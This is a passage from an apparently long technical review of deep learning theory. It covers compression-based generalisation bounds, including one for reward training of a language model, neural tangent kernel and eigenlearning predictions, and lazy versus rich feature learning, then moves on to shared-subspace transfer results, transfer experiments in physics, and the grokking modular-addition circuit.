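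Wilson calls this kind of graded preference a soft inductive bias. It rules nothing out, whereas a quadratic model rules out every curve with a cubic term. But engineers do not write a graded penalty into a neural network, so its preference for simplicity must have another origin. For linear models trained by least squares, part of that origin is known exactly. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of training inputs. The only exact fit of that form is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent therefore finds this fit without an explicit penalty on large weights.

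No comparable proof covers deep networks. Wilson argues that fits which generalise well take up much more of the space of possible parameters than fits which don't, and that this imbalance grows with the size of the network. A fit that still holds after small changes to its parameters occupies a large region and needs less precision to write down. In one experiment that Wilson cites, Chiang and colleagues (2022) drew parameters at random, without gradient descent, until a draw had a low loss. This is practical only for small problems, but the resulting networks predicted new examples about as well as trained ones. The result suggests that the preference for fits that generalise comes largely from how parameters map to functions, and that gradient descent adds less than many researchers had assumed.

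An argument from volume can show that networks strongly favour some solutions over others, but not that the favoured solutions are good. A commenter on the online post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* makes this point about singular learning theory, a mathematical treatment of the same idea.

### From a short description to a guarantee

An old theorem quantifies the preference for simple functions. Suppose we choose a function $h$ before seeing any data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the probability that $h$'s true error exceeds its error on $n$ independent examples by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But training chooses a function after seeing the data, and among very many candidates, a bad one may have a low error on the examples by luck.

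The remedy is to share out the permitted probability of failure in advance. Give each function a weight $P(h)$, with weights that sum to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2}=\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The chance that any function at all exceeds its own limit is at most the sum of the shares, which is $\delta$. The limit therefore holds for whichever function training picks, however it was found. If all $N$ functions in a finite class have equal weight, then $\ln(1/P(h))=\ln N$ and every function pays for the size of the whole class. The alternative is to halve the weight for each extra bit needed to write the function down. For a model that compresses to a file of $C$ bits, this gives

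$$\text{error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln2+2\ln C+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the small term $2\ln C$ pays for marking where the file ends.

With a million examples and $\delta=0.05$, a model that compresses to 100,000 bits has a penalty of about 0.19, so a training error of 2% guarantees a true error of at most 21%, with 95% confidence. At 10 million bits the penalty is 1.86, and the bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 1. The penalty reaches 1 at about 2.9 bits per example, so a network with a billion parameters, stored uncompressed at 16 bits each, would need more than five billion examples before the formula guaranteed anything.

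The bound differs for true and random labels. Random labels in ten classes carry about 3.3 bits each, and no code can shorten them reliably. A network that reproduces them therefore needs a description of at least that many bits per example, so the penalty is at least $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}\approx1.07$ however many examples there are. True labels allow a much shorter description. Lotfi and colleagues proved in 2022, with 95% confidence, that the error of one network with millions of parameters, trained on the true CIFAR-10 labels, was at most 16.6%. A measure of capacity cannot distinguish true labels from random ones because it depends only on the class of functions, which is the same for both.

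Sterkenburg and colleagues nevertheless think that the appeal to simplicity leaves a gap. The classical theorems link generalisation to the capacity of a class of functions, and they apply equally to a small class containing only complicated functions. Newer accounts refer to the simplicity of the single function that training picks. How simple a function looks depends on the language used to describe it, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity with generalisation. In their view, the word "simplicity" makes a large assumption about the world look like a familiar rule of method.

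The compression bound supports much of their complaint, because it does not explain why trained networks have short files. The proof works for any code chosen before the data arrive, even one that gives the shortest files to the most convoluted functions. The bound under that code would be valid but useless, because networks trained on photographs would have long files. The theorem shows only that a network that fits its data and has a short file, under a code chosen in advance, will probably do well on new examples from the same source. Networks trained on real data do have short files under ordinary codes, but this is a discovery about networks and the world, not a consequence of the theorem.

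### A guarantee for reward training

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) provide the first useful bound of this kind for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on a model with billions of parameters. Their paper, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the bound for Qwen3.5-4B, which has four billion parameters.

The model answers the same question differently each time. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by drawing the random numbers first. They add an independent random number, from a suitable distribution, to the score of each possible token and choose the token with the highest total. Each token still has exactly its usual probability, but the whole answer is now a fixed function of the question, the random numbers and the model, so the proof above applies with little change.

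The larger difficulty is the length of the description, because describing all four billion parameters would make the bound far too loose to guarantee anything. But the base model existed before the reward training, so the description only has to cover what that training changed. To keep the change small, the researchers trained a teacher in the ordinary way, then trained a student to match the teacher's token probabilities on answers the student generated. The student began as the same base model and could adjust only 16 numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 numbers in all. The researchers then rounded each number to one of five values. The bound depends only on the final student, so the teacher's size does not affect it.

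They did this separately in four domains. For each student they measured accuracy on 4,096 problems from the training set, with 64 answers to each. The guaranteed accuracy is the measured accuracy minus a deduction, which depends on the number of training problems and the length of the description. Their formula gives these deductions at 95% confidence:

| Domain | Training problems | Description of the change (bits) | Deduction (percentage points) |
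|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracies were 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

A description of 7,726 bits is less than a kilobyte, or about 0.017 bits for each mathematics problem. That is too small to store the answers, so what the student learned must apply to new problems of the same kind. Reward training therefore added very little information to the base model, which fits the earlier finding that reward training needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time. The bound excludes the information already in the base model, so it doesn't explain that model's abilities. It also assumes that the base model was fixed independently of the training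 problems, which is hard to be sure of when the problems are public and the pretraining data are vast.

The guarantee covers only the compressed students. When Zhu and colleagues trained the small set of numbers directly on rewards, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy fell by 15% on average. With ordinary low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts far more numbers, the bounds for this model were too loose to guarantee anything. Most models in use have had that kind of training or more extensive training. They may generalise just as well, but this method cannot prove that they do.

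Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other three domains, which gives twelve pairs. In nine of them, the student's guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's. Mathematics was the best domain to train on. The mathematics student's guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the base model's, the largest gain of any pair. Mathematics was also the hardest domain to improve by training on another domain, and the student trained on database queries was 4.0 points below the base model on mathematics. On database queries, every student trained on another domain had a guaranteed accuracy below 13%.

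These cross-domain figures are a different kind of evidence from the others. The researchers needed problems from the new domain and a program to check the answers. The student had not trained on those problems, so the length of its description drops out of the formula, leaving only the ordinary sampling error of a test, which is about 2.4 points with 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each. The bounds therefore measure transfer, with a margin of error, but nobody could have used them to predict from the mathematics training alone that general knowledge would gain so much and programming less.

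### When a network is exactly a kernel regression

A compression bound applies after training and gives only an upper limit on the error on new examples. Theorists can calculate before training which functions one idealised kind of network will learn and how many examples it will need to learn them.

Consider one step of gradient descent on squared error. For a training example $(x',y')$, the step changes the parameters by $-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To a first approximation, the output for some other input $x$ then changes by

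$$-\eta\,(f(x')-y')\,K(x,x'),\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

The neural tangent kernel, $K(x,x')$, measures the similarity between $x$ and $x'$. It is large when the parameters that affect the output for $x'$ also affect the output for $x$, so training on one example also changes the output for the other. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes as the parameters change. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that it stays fixed in a network with infinitely wide layers and the usual scaling of the starting parameters. Each parameter moves by a negligible amount, but there are so many that the output still changes a great deal.

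Such a network, trained until it fits the data exactly, computes a kernel regression. Its prediction is a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

with the weights $a_i$ chosen so that $\hat f$ passes through every training point. The idealisation is less extreme than it sounds. According to Simon (2021), in *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization*, the infinite-width results usually become accurate at widths in the hundreds.

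Every kernel has its own set of basic patterns, the functions $\phi_i$ for which averaging $K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')$ over the inputs $x'$ gives back $\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x)$. On a circle, for example, they are waves, and the slower waves usually have the larger $\lambda$. Any target function is a sum of these patterns in various amounts. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, derive how much of each pattern the fitted function recovers on average from $n$ examples:

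$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa},\qquad\text{with }\kappa\text{ fixed by}\qquad\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}=n.$$

Suppose a kernel has four patterns, with $\lambda$ equal to 8, 4, 1 and 1, and there are two examples. Then $\kappa\approx2.35$ and the patterns are learned to degrees 0.77, 0.63, 0.30 and 0.30, which sum to 2. A third example lowers $\kappa$ to about 0.65 and raises the degrees to 0.93, 0.86, 0.61 and 0.61. The weak patterns gain the most because the strong ones were already mostly learned.

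The formula for each degree is an approximation, but the theorem that the degrees sum to the number of examples is exact. It is similar to the no-free-lunch theorem but sharper, because it needs only a single complete set of patterns rather than an average over every possible function. It shows that a kernel which learns some of these patterns faster must learn others more slowly. The researchers tested the theorem on a circle of ten points, using each of the ten patterns in turn as the target. The degrees summed to the number of examples exactly for kernel regression and approximately for real trained networks.

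The expected squared error on new examples follows from the same quantities:

$$E=\frac{n}{n-\sum_iL_i^2}\left(\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\varepsilon^2\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the amount of pattern $i$ in the target and $\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels. With two examples and no noise, the error is 0.12 if the target is the first pattern. If the target is the third, the error is 1.19, which is worse than the error of 1 from always answering zero. The network has mistaken a weak pattern for strong ones. The same preference that makes the first target easy makes the third harder than knowing nothing.

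The fraction at the front of the formula multiplies the noise, and it explains double descent. Keep two examples and give the kernel more and more patterns, as a larger model would have:

| Strengths of the available patterns | Degree to which the first is learned | Factor multiplying the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 8, 4 | 1.00 | infinite |
| 8, 4, 1, 1 | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| 8, 4 and ten of strength 1 | 0.51 | 1.3 |

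With two patterns and two examples, exactly one combination of the patterns fits the labels, and it has to fit all the noise in them too. With more patterns than examples, the noise spreads over many patterns and does less damage. But the model also learns less of the first pattern, so a bigger model gains overall only if the noise matters enough or the target contains some of the added patterns. The formula is accurate for large samples, and the table would be the same for 200 examples with each pattern repeated a hundred times. A small penalty on the size of the fit also removes the peak.

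Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared these predictions with real networks that had four hidden layers of 500 units. The targets were artificial patterns and pairs of classes from two image collections, one of them CIFAR-10. The predictions matched the results well, and in one task they did so even for networks 20 units wide.

The kernel theory also shows how much depends on the definition of simplicity. The parity problem is to decide whether a string of $d$ bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A program for this fits on one line, so parity is among the simplest functions by the standard of compression. But for the kernel of a standard fully connected network, it is the weakest of an exponentially large family of patterns. With labels of +1 and −1, reducing this kernel's squared error to 0.25 takes at least $2^{d-1}/2$ examples, a quarter of all possible strings. For 21 bits, that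 is 524,288 examples. A preference for short programs and a preference for strong kernel patterns would therefore lead to opposite expectations about parity, the kind of ambiguity Sterkenburg and colleagues had in mind.

### How far the theory reaches

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) treats such calculations as early parts of a "learning mechanics", a theory that would predict averages over training much as physics predicts the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. One of its main examples is the kernel theory, which predicts the error on any target from the architecture and the statistics of the inputs, and reproduces double descent. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning a language model changes its parameters so little that the kernel approximation nearly holds.

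The kernel theory often overestimates how many examples a real network needs, because a network with a fixed kernel cannot learn new features. A small change in set-up can decide whether a network learns them. In one experiment, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a smaller one. With its output multiplied by 30, the loss fell while the hidden weights barely moved, as in the kernel theory. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the smaller network. Theorists have since found a different infinite-width limit in which features do change, but the mathematics is harder and covers fewer cases.

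As parameters, data and computing power increase, a model's loss on new text falls along a smooth power law. Engineers rely on this pattern to plan training runs, but it lacks an explanation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues report that no theory can yet predict the law's exponent from the data and architecture across realistic settings.

The online post *Quick Paper Review* is not convinced by the paper's argument that some theory will emerge, and is even less convinced that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer says the theory has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The main exception is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and starting parameters as a network grows, but simple toy models can produce those rules too. The reviewer also notes that the theory isn't meant to identify which algorithm a particular network has learned. A few days later, after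 reading more of the work on infinite width, the reviewer partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* and credited that work with cumulative progress and confirmed predictions. The reviewer still held that nobody has established why networks with more parameters than examples generalise, and that the random-label experiment remains damning for the older kinds of bound.

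Wilson would dispute the last point, and the evidence on compression bounds supports Wilson. These bounds give useful numbers for real networks and distinguish true labels from random ones. But the reviewer has the better case on the broader question. The bounds take as given that trained networks are compressible, and the kernel theory takes as given a kernel that suits the data, so neither explains why the functions that networks tend to learn match the world.

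This gap matters much more when the domain changes than it does for new examples from the same source, where a held-out test will show whether the match is good. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* notes that writing Ruby code is obviously closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but that nobody has a principled way to work this out from the three loss functions alone. The wide-network kernel does assign a similarity to any two inputs, including a problem about integrals and a question about a tenant's deposit, but this similarity comes from the architecture and the random starting parameters, before the network has been trained on either subject.

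## How features learned on one task help on another

A network with a fixed kernel can transfer some of what it learns in mathematics to law, but only through similarities between inputs that were set before training. Training can't give it a better way to represent a legal question unless its features change. When they do, a quantity the network learned to compute for one task may also be needed for another.

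### Lazy and rich training

Theorists call training lazy if the hidden features barely change, and rich if they change a lot. The network with 200 hidden units in the previous section did either, depending on whether its output was multiplied by 30 or by 0.1. A network with a single hidden unit shows why the multiplier matters:

$$f(x)=m\,a\,(w\cdot x),$$

where $w$ is the list of input weights, $a$ is the output weight and $m$ is a multiplier that training leaves alone. To change the output by 1, training has to change $a(w\cdot x)$ by $1/m$. At $m=30$ that is about 0.03, so $w$ hardly moves. At $m=0.1$ it is 10, and $w$ has to move a long way.

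The neural tangent kernel of this small network is

$$K(x,x')=m^2\big[(w\cdot x)(w\cdot x')+a^2\,x\cdot x'\big].$$

Set $m=1$ and let the target be the first of 1,000 input coordinates. Training from a small start ends near $a=1$ and $w=(1,0,\dots,0)$, where the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=2x_1x'_1+x_2x'_2+\dots+x_{1000}x'_{1000}.$$

The first coordinate now counts twice as much as any other towards the similarity of two inputs. In a chain of ten such layers, it would count ten times as much. This gives the network a head start on a second task that depends on the first coordinate. Under lazy training, $w$ stays close to its random initial value, so learning the first task doesn't help with the second.

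In very wide networks, the initial size of the last layer's weights determines whether training is lazy or rich. Shrinking those weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{width}}$ gives lazy training, while shrinking them in proportion to $1/\text{width}$ forces the features to change, as Simon and colleagues recount in their case for a learning mechanics. According to the tutorial *The lazy (NTK) and rich ($\mu$P) regimes* (2024), understanding rich training as thoroughly as lazy training is arguably the main open problem for a theory of practical deep learning.

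Kernel regression can still match a network after rich training, provided that it uses the similarity measure, or kernel, that training produced rather than the one the network started with. *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019) computed the kernel of networks at the end of training and used it for ordinary kernel regression. The error on new examples was essentially the same as the networks' own.

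The difference between rich and lazy networks is clear on tasks that need an abstract feature. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025), networks had to judge whether two symbols were the same. A hidden unit is useful for this if its weights for the second symbol are the negative of its weights for the first. It then computes $w\cdot(x_1-x_2)$, which is zero for every matching pair, including pairs of symbols the network has never seen. Rich networks reached the best possible accuracy once they had trained on enough symbols. Lazy networks cannot form such weights, so they have to rely on statistical differences between matching and non-matching pairs. This takes much more data, and the amount needed rose steadily as training became less rich.

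*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that the labels "lazy" and "rich" are too coarse. Networks with different architectures, objectives and starting points can all undergo rich training yet favour different features. This is a serious objection for transfer because a feature that has changed isn't necessarily useful for another task.

### Ten combinations of a thousand inputs

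The standard mathematical model of useful shared features is a collection of linear regressions. Each input is a list of $d=1{,}000$ numbers. There are many tasks, but every one of them depends on the input only through the same $r=10$ weighted combinations. For task $t$,

$$y=\alpha_t\cdot(B^\top x)+\varepsilon,$$

where $B^\top x$ computes the ten combinations, $\alpha_t$ holds the task's own ten coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The combinations span a ten-dimensional subspace of the input space. A learner who knows this subspace has ten coefficients to fit for a new task. A learner who doesn't has 1,000.

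*On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, a self-described hot take posted on a forum, suggests that networks resemble regression only because they contain low-dimensional features of this kind. In its account, each training step mostly affects a small cluster of similar inputs, and such clusters don't exist in high dimensions. Cutting every axis in half divides a ten-dimensional space into 1,024 cells, which a modest dataset can fill, but it divides a 1,000-dimensional space into about $10^{301}$, far too many for any dataset to fill.

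How could anyone find the subspace? Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations*, give a short method. Suppose the input coordinates are independent and Gaussian, and that they and the noise have variance 1. For a single task with direction $\beta=B\alpha_t$,

$$\mathbb E\big[y^2\,xx^\top\big]=2\beta\beta^\top+(1+\|\beta\|^2)\,I.$$

Inputs with large outputs tend to lie along $\beta$, so weighting each input by $y^2$ stretches the cloud of inputs in that direction. The average over all tasks is a matrix with larger eigenvalues in the ten directions of the subspace and equal, smaller eigenvalues in the other 990. Its ten leading eigenvectors therefore estimate the subspace.

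This method doesn't have to learn any single task. With roughly $dr=10{,}000$ tasks, ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs only a few examples of each, even though that is too few to learn any one of them.

A neural network doesn't compute this matrix, but there are reasons to think that gradient descent ends up somewhere similar. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove that if a learner fits $B$ and all the coefficients together, with a mild penalty and enough data, every local minimum within reasonable bounds lies close to the true subspace. For nonlinear networks, Simon and colleagues describe an approximate rule that other researchers found by experiment. After training, the first-layer weights $W$ roughly satisfy

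$$W^\top W\;\propto\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\big].$$

If $f$ depends on only ten combinations of the inputs, its gradient always lies in their span, so the rule implies that the first layer concentrates on those ten directions. The rule is inexact, and theorists have only partly explained it.

The payoff comes with a new task. Let $n_1$ be the number of examples from all the earlier tasks together and $n_2$ the number from the new one. Up to constants and logarithms, Tripuraneni and colleagues bound the excess squared error on the new task by

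$$\frac{dr^2}{n_1}+\frac{r}{n_2},\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{d}{n_2}$$

for a learner who starts from scratch. The first term is the cost of a slightly wrong subspace, and the second is the cost of fitting ten coefficients. With ten million earlier examples, the first term is 0.01:

| Examples of the new task | Error from scratch | Error with learned features | Examples saved |
|---|---|---|---|
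| 500 | 2.0 | 0.030 | 32,800 |
| 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.012 | 78,300 |
| 99,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.010 | −900,000 |

The last column shows the measure that Hernandez and colleagues used for English and Python. The table uses the bounds in place of exact errors, so only its overall pattern is meaningful.

The pattern in the model looks similar to the one in the Python experiments. In those experiments, the saving relative to the data in hand shrank by a factor of 6.6 for each tenfold increase in Python data. In the model, it shrinks by a factor of about 4 between the first two rows. In both cases, the advantage can become a disadvantage when there is plenty of data for the new task. This happens in the model because the estimated subspace is slightly tilted, and new examples cannot correct the tilt while the features stay frozen.

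That can't be the whole explanation for Python, because fine-tuning could change the features there. Nothing in the model corresponds to the finding that larger networks save more data, either.

### What the theorem needs

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar result under weaker assumptions about the inputs, with conditions that are easier to compare with practice. The new task must depend on the input through the same ten combinations as the old ones. The coefficients of the old tasks must together cover all ten directions about equally strongly. The old inputs must vary in every direction that the new inputs do. If they vary only a tenth as much in some direction, the guarantee about the subspace becomes ten times weaker. In this set-up, each old task needs many more than 1,000 examples, and the new task needs many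 more than ten.

Suppose the old tasks use only nine of the ten combinations. The data then contain no information about the tenth, which could be any direction in the remaining 991 dimensions. A new task that uses all ten equally loses a tenth of its signal, and more examples won't recover it while the features stay frozen. The learned features are useless for a new task that depends only on the tenth combination.

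A direction that few tasks depend on causes a milder form of the same problem. In *The Geometry of Multitask Learning*, Cai, Chakraborty and Kpotufe (2026) work out how the error in the subspace depends on its weakest direction. In their example, all tasks but one depend on a first direction, and the last task depends on a second. With $n$ examples per task, their rate for the squared error in the subspace is about $d/n$, which does not depend on the number of tasks $T$. At $d=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, the error is about 0.01 with either ten tasks or ten thousand.

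Once the tasks outnumber the examples per task, the rate becomes $dT/n^2$. At a million tasks the error is about 0.1, so adding more of the common task makes the rare direction harder to find. The number of tasks in a training set is therefore a poor measure of its breadth. Cai and colleagues assume that all tasks share the subspace exactly and that the learner knows its dimension, but real data will satisfy neither assumption.

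More variety among tasks can also hurt. *Effects of Structural Allocation of Geometric Task Diversity in Linear Meta-Learning Models* (2025) considers tasks that lie near the shared subspace but not quite in it, and defines diversity as the share of their variation that falls outside it. Too much of this diversity makes a model fit unrelated patterns and generalise worse. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires variety inside the subspace.

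Du and colleagues extend their result to nonlinear features, including those of a network with one hidden layer. The term for learning the features then depends on how complicated the class of possible features is. The extension requires all tasks to draw their inputs from the same distribution, as when the tasks are different yes-or-no questions about photographs from one collection. Mathematics problems and legal questions don't meet this requirement. The theorem explains how one set of features can serve many tasks within a domain, but only experiments can establish whether two domains have a subspace in common.

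### Moving features between tasks

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, ran the classic experiment on image classifiers. They copied the lower layers of a trained network into a new one and trained the layers above on a different task, varying how many layers they copied. First-layer features, which mostly respond to edges and blobs of colour, appear in networks trained on many kinds of images and don't seem tied to any one task. Higher layers were more specialised, so copying them reduced performance on the new task.

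Yosinski and colleagues had expected that, but they also found an unexpected drop in performance. Neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another, and cutting the network between them made the upper layers harder to train.

Features transferred less well as the two tasks became less alike, but even features from a distant task could be better than random ones. Lazy training relies on roughly random features, so this is fairly direct evidence that learned features provide a benefit that a fixed kernel can't.

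Only part of the benefit comes from features that recognise objects. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys most visible objects but preserves simple statistics such as colours and local textures. Pretraining still helped to some extent, which they attribute to those low-level statistics. On its own, a rise in scores after pretraining is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share any sophisticated feature.

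Neyshabur and colleagues also found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained parameters stay close together, in one basin of low loss, and have similar features. This fits the evidence in the previous section that fine-tuning a language model is nearly linear in its parameters. Pretraining would then be in the rich regime, with fine-tuning close to the lazy one. Fine-tuning on mathematics would be close to kernel regression with a kernel built during pretraining, and the similarity between the integral and the deposit would reflect everything the base model learned from its text. This account probably fits short fine-tuning better than long reward training.

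Some of the clearest recent measurements of how much pretraining reduces the need for training examples come from physics, where examples are hard to produce. *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation based inference* trains networks to infer properties of the universe from maps of dark matter. Realistic simulations, which include the behaviour of gas, take far more computation than simulations of dark matter alone. Pretraining on the dark matter simulations cut the number of realistic simulations needed by a factor of between 8 and 15, depending on the model and the measure of success.

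Reinforcement learning can also benefit from training on an earlier task. *Exploring Line Bundle Standard Models with Transformers* (2026) uses it to search for versions of string theory that reproduce the known particles. In one case, a policy trained under one symmetry condition and then moved to another found its first solution after about 208,000 attempts on average, against 1.19 million for a policy trained from scratch. Across the three runs, the transferred policy needed 3 to 16 times fewer attempts. Before any training on the new condition, it earned a reward of about 0.75, compared with about 0.26 for an untrained policy.

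These gains are large, but the tasks in each pair are closely related. Dark matter behaves in much the same way in both kinds of simulation, and the two string-theory searches differ in a single condition. Neither result gives much reason to expect a similar gain from transfer between mathematics and law.

### When pretraining misleads

In the table above, learned features hurt only when the new task has plenty of data. Transfer can also hurt when data are scarce, if the two tasks conflict. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) analyses this for a pair of tasks and the perceptron, one of the simplest trainable classifiers. In this setting, transfer switches sharply from harmful to helpful once the tasks are similar enough.

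In one example from cosmology, the source of the conflict is fairly clear. *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (2025) pretrained networks on simulations of the standard model of cosmology, then fine-tuned them on smaller sets of simulations with new physics, such as neutrinos with mass. The input was a power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clumps at each scale. The output was a list of physical parameters, including the neutrino mass and $\sigma_8$, a measure of how clumpy matter is overall.

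With the ordinary power spectrum, pretraining modestly improved estimates of some parameters when simulations were very scarce, but did little or nothing for neutrino mass. The marked power spectrum is a variant much more sensitive to neutrino mass. With this variant and few new simulations, the pretrained networks were noticeably worse than networks trained from scratch at estimating both neutrino mass and $\sigma_8$.

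The likely reason is that massive neutrinos and a lower $\sigma_8$ both reduce clumping at small scales. The researchers examined which parts of the spectrum drove each estimate, first in a network pretrained on 22,000 standard simulations and then after fine-tuning on 50 simulations with massive neutrinos. Before fine-tuning, strong clumping at small scales raised the estimate of $\sigma_8$. Afterwards, small scales mainly drove the estimate of neutrino mass, their effect on the $\sigma_8$ estimate had reversed, and the network relied more on large scales for $\sigma_8$. Fine-tuning therefore had to reverse a relationship learned from far more simulations. The ordinary spectrum contains little information about neutrino mass on its own, which would explain why pretraining on it did less damage.

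The researchers got the worst results when they froze the features, using the pretrained network to reduce each spectrum to ten numbers and training a new network on those. This often caused severe negative transfer. The shared-subspace model suggests that the ten numbers probably didn't include a feature that separates neutrino mass from $\sigma_8$, because pretraining didn't require one. The researchers got the best results by fine-tuning a network they had pretrained with spare outputs for the parameters to be added later.

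Pretraining helped with one kind of departure from the standard pattern of density fluctuations in the early universe. It improved the estimates of every parameter except two, which stayed about the same. This departure has little effect on how the spectrum depends on most of the standard parameters. All these simulations look much alike, including those where pretraining hurt, so similarity between datasets doesn't reliably predict transfer. Pretraining hurts when a new cause affects the data in nearly the same way as one the network has already been trained on.

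### Whether different networks learn the same features

If networks trained on very different data learned the same features, those features would presumably reflect the world more than any one dataset, which would make them good candidates for use across domains. In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that networks are converging on one universal, "Platonic" representation. According to Simon and colleagues, Huh's group found that better-performing language models have internal representations more like those of vision models, and that the resemblance is stronger in larger models.

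Simon and colleagues collect other evidence that different networks converge on similar solutions. Networks trained to classify objects and networks trained to classify scenes learn similar features. Image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. For some simplified networks, theorists can prove this convergence, and work from 2026 traces it to statistical structure in the data.

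Resemblance between two networks is hard to measure because their neurons differ, so researchers compare how each network arranges the same items. Suppose one network places cat, dog, car and lorry along a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another places them at 0, 1, 2.5 and 3.5. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both, so by that measure the networks match perfectly. But the gap between dog and car is nine times the gap between cat and dog in the first network, and only one and a half times in the second.

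According to Simon and colleagues, Gröger and colleagues showed in 2026 that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the measure researchers choose. Simon and colleagues still see a general trend towards similarity, but they list how strong it is and in which settings it holds among the field's open problems.

Even strong evidence that language and vision models converge on similar representations would not show whether training on mathematics helps a network with law. The comparison gives two networks matching items, such as a caption and its photograph, and tests whether both networks arrange their items alike. Transfer requires a single network to use the same features for items that don't match. Two networks could place their items at the same distances from one another and still both keep mathematics and law in separate subspaces.

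## When the fitted function is a general procedure

Shared features explain how one task can help another, but a network also has to compute its output from those features. A child who has learned column addition can add any two ten-digit numbers with a table of 200 entries, one for each pair of digits with or without a carry. A table of every such sum would need about $10^{20}$ entries, and knowing some of them would not help with the rest. Similarly, a neural network may generalise widely when it learns a procedure and narrowly when it stores cases.

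### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood example began with *Grokking*, in which Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to fill the gaps in tables of operations such as addition and division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 starts again from 0 after 96, as a clock starts again after 12. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4.

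In one run, the network trained on half of the division table and fitted those answers almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. It had very little success on the other half for 100,000 steps, then got nearly all of it right by about a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed success grokking.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. Their main network learned to add numbers modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, then rose to nearly 100%.

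The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Adding the angles gives 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or 2 o'clock. This is correct because 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 modulo 12.

The network never handles the angles themselves. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, then combines them with two identities from trigonometry. If $w$ is the angle for one step round the circle,

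$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\,\cos wb+\cos wa\,\sin wb.$$

For 9 the cosine and sine are 0 and −1, and for 5 they are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The last layer then scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$. The score is 1 for the right answer, 2; 0.87 for its neighbours, 1 and 3; and −1 for 8, on the opposite side of the clock.

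With 113 positions on a circle, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, so an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times 3.2°. At the right answer, all five cosines equal 1, so they add up to 5 if weighted equally. At an answer that is one too high, they are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, which add up to about −2.

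Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. When they deleted everything from its output except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead deleted the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. These tests are much stronger evidence than finding circles in the weights, because they show that the network's answers depend on the circles. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the same method in a recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, and confirmed it with similar interventions.

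### Why success comes late

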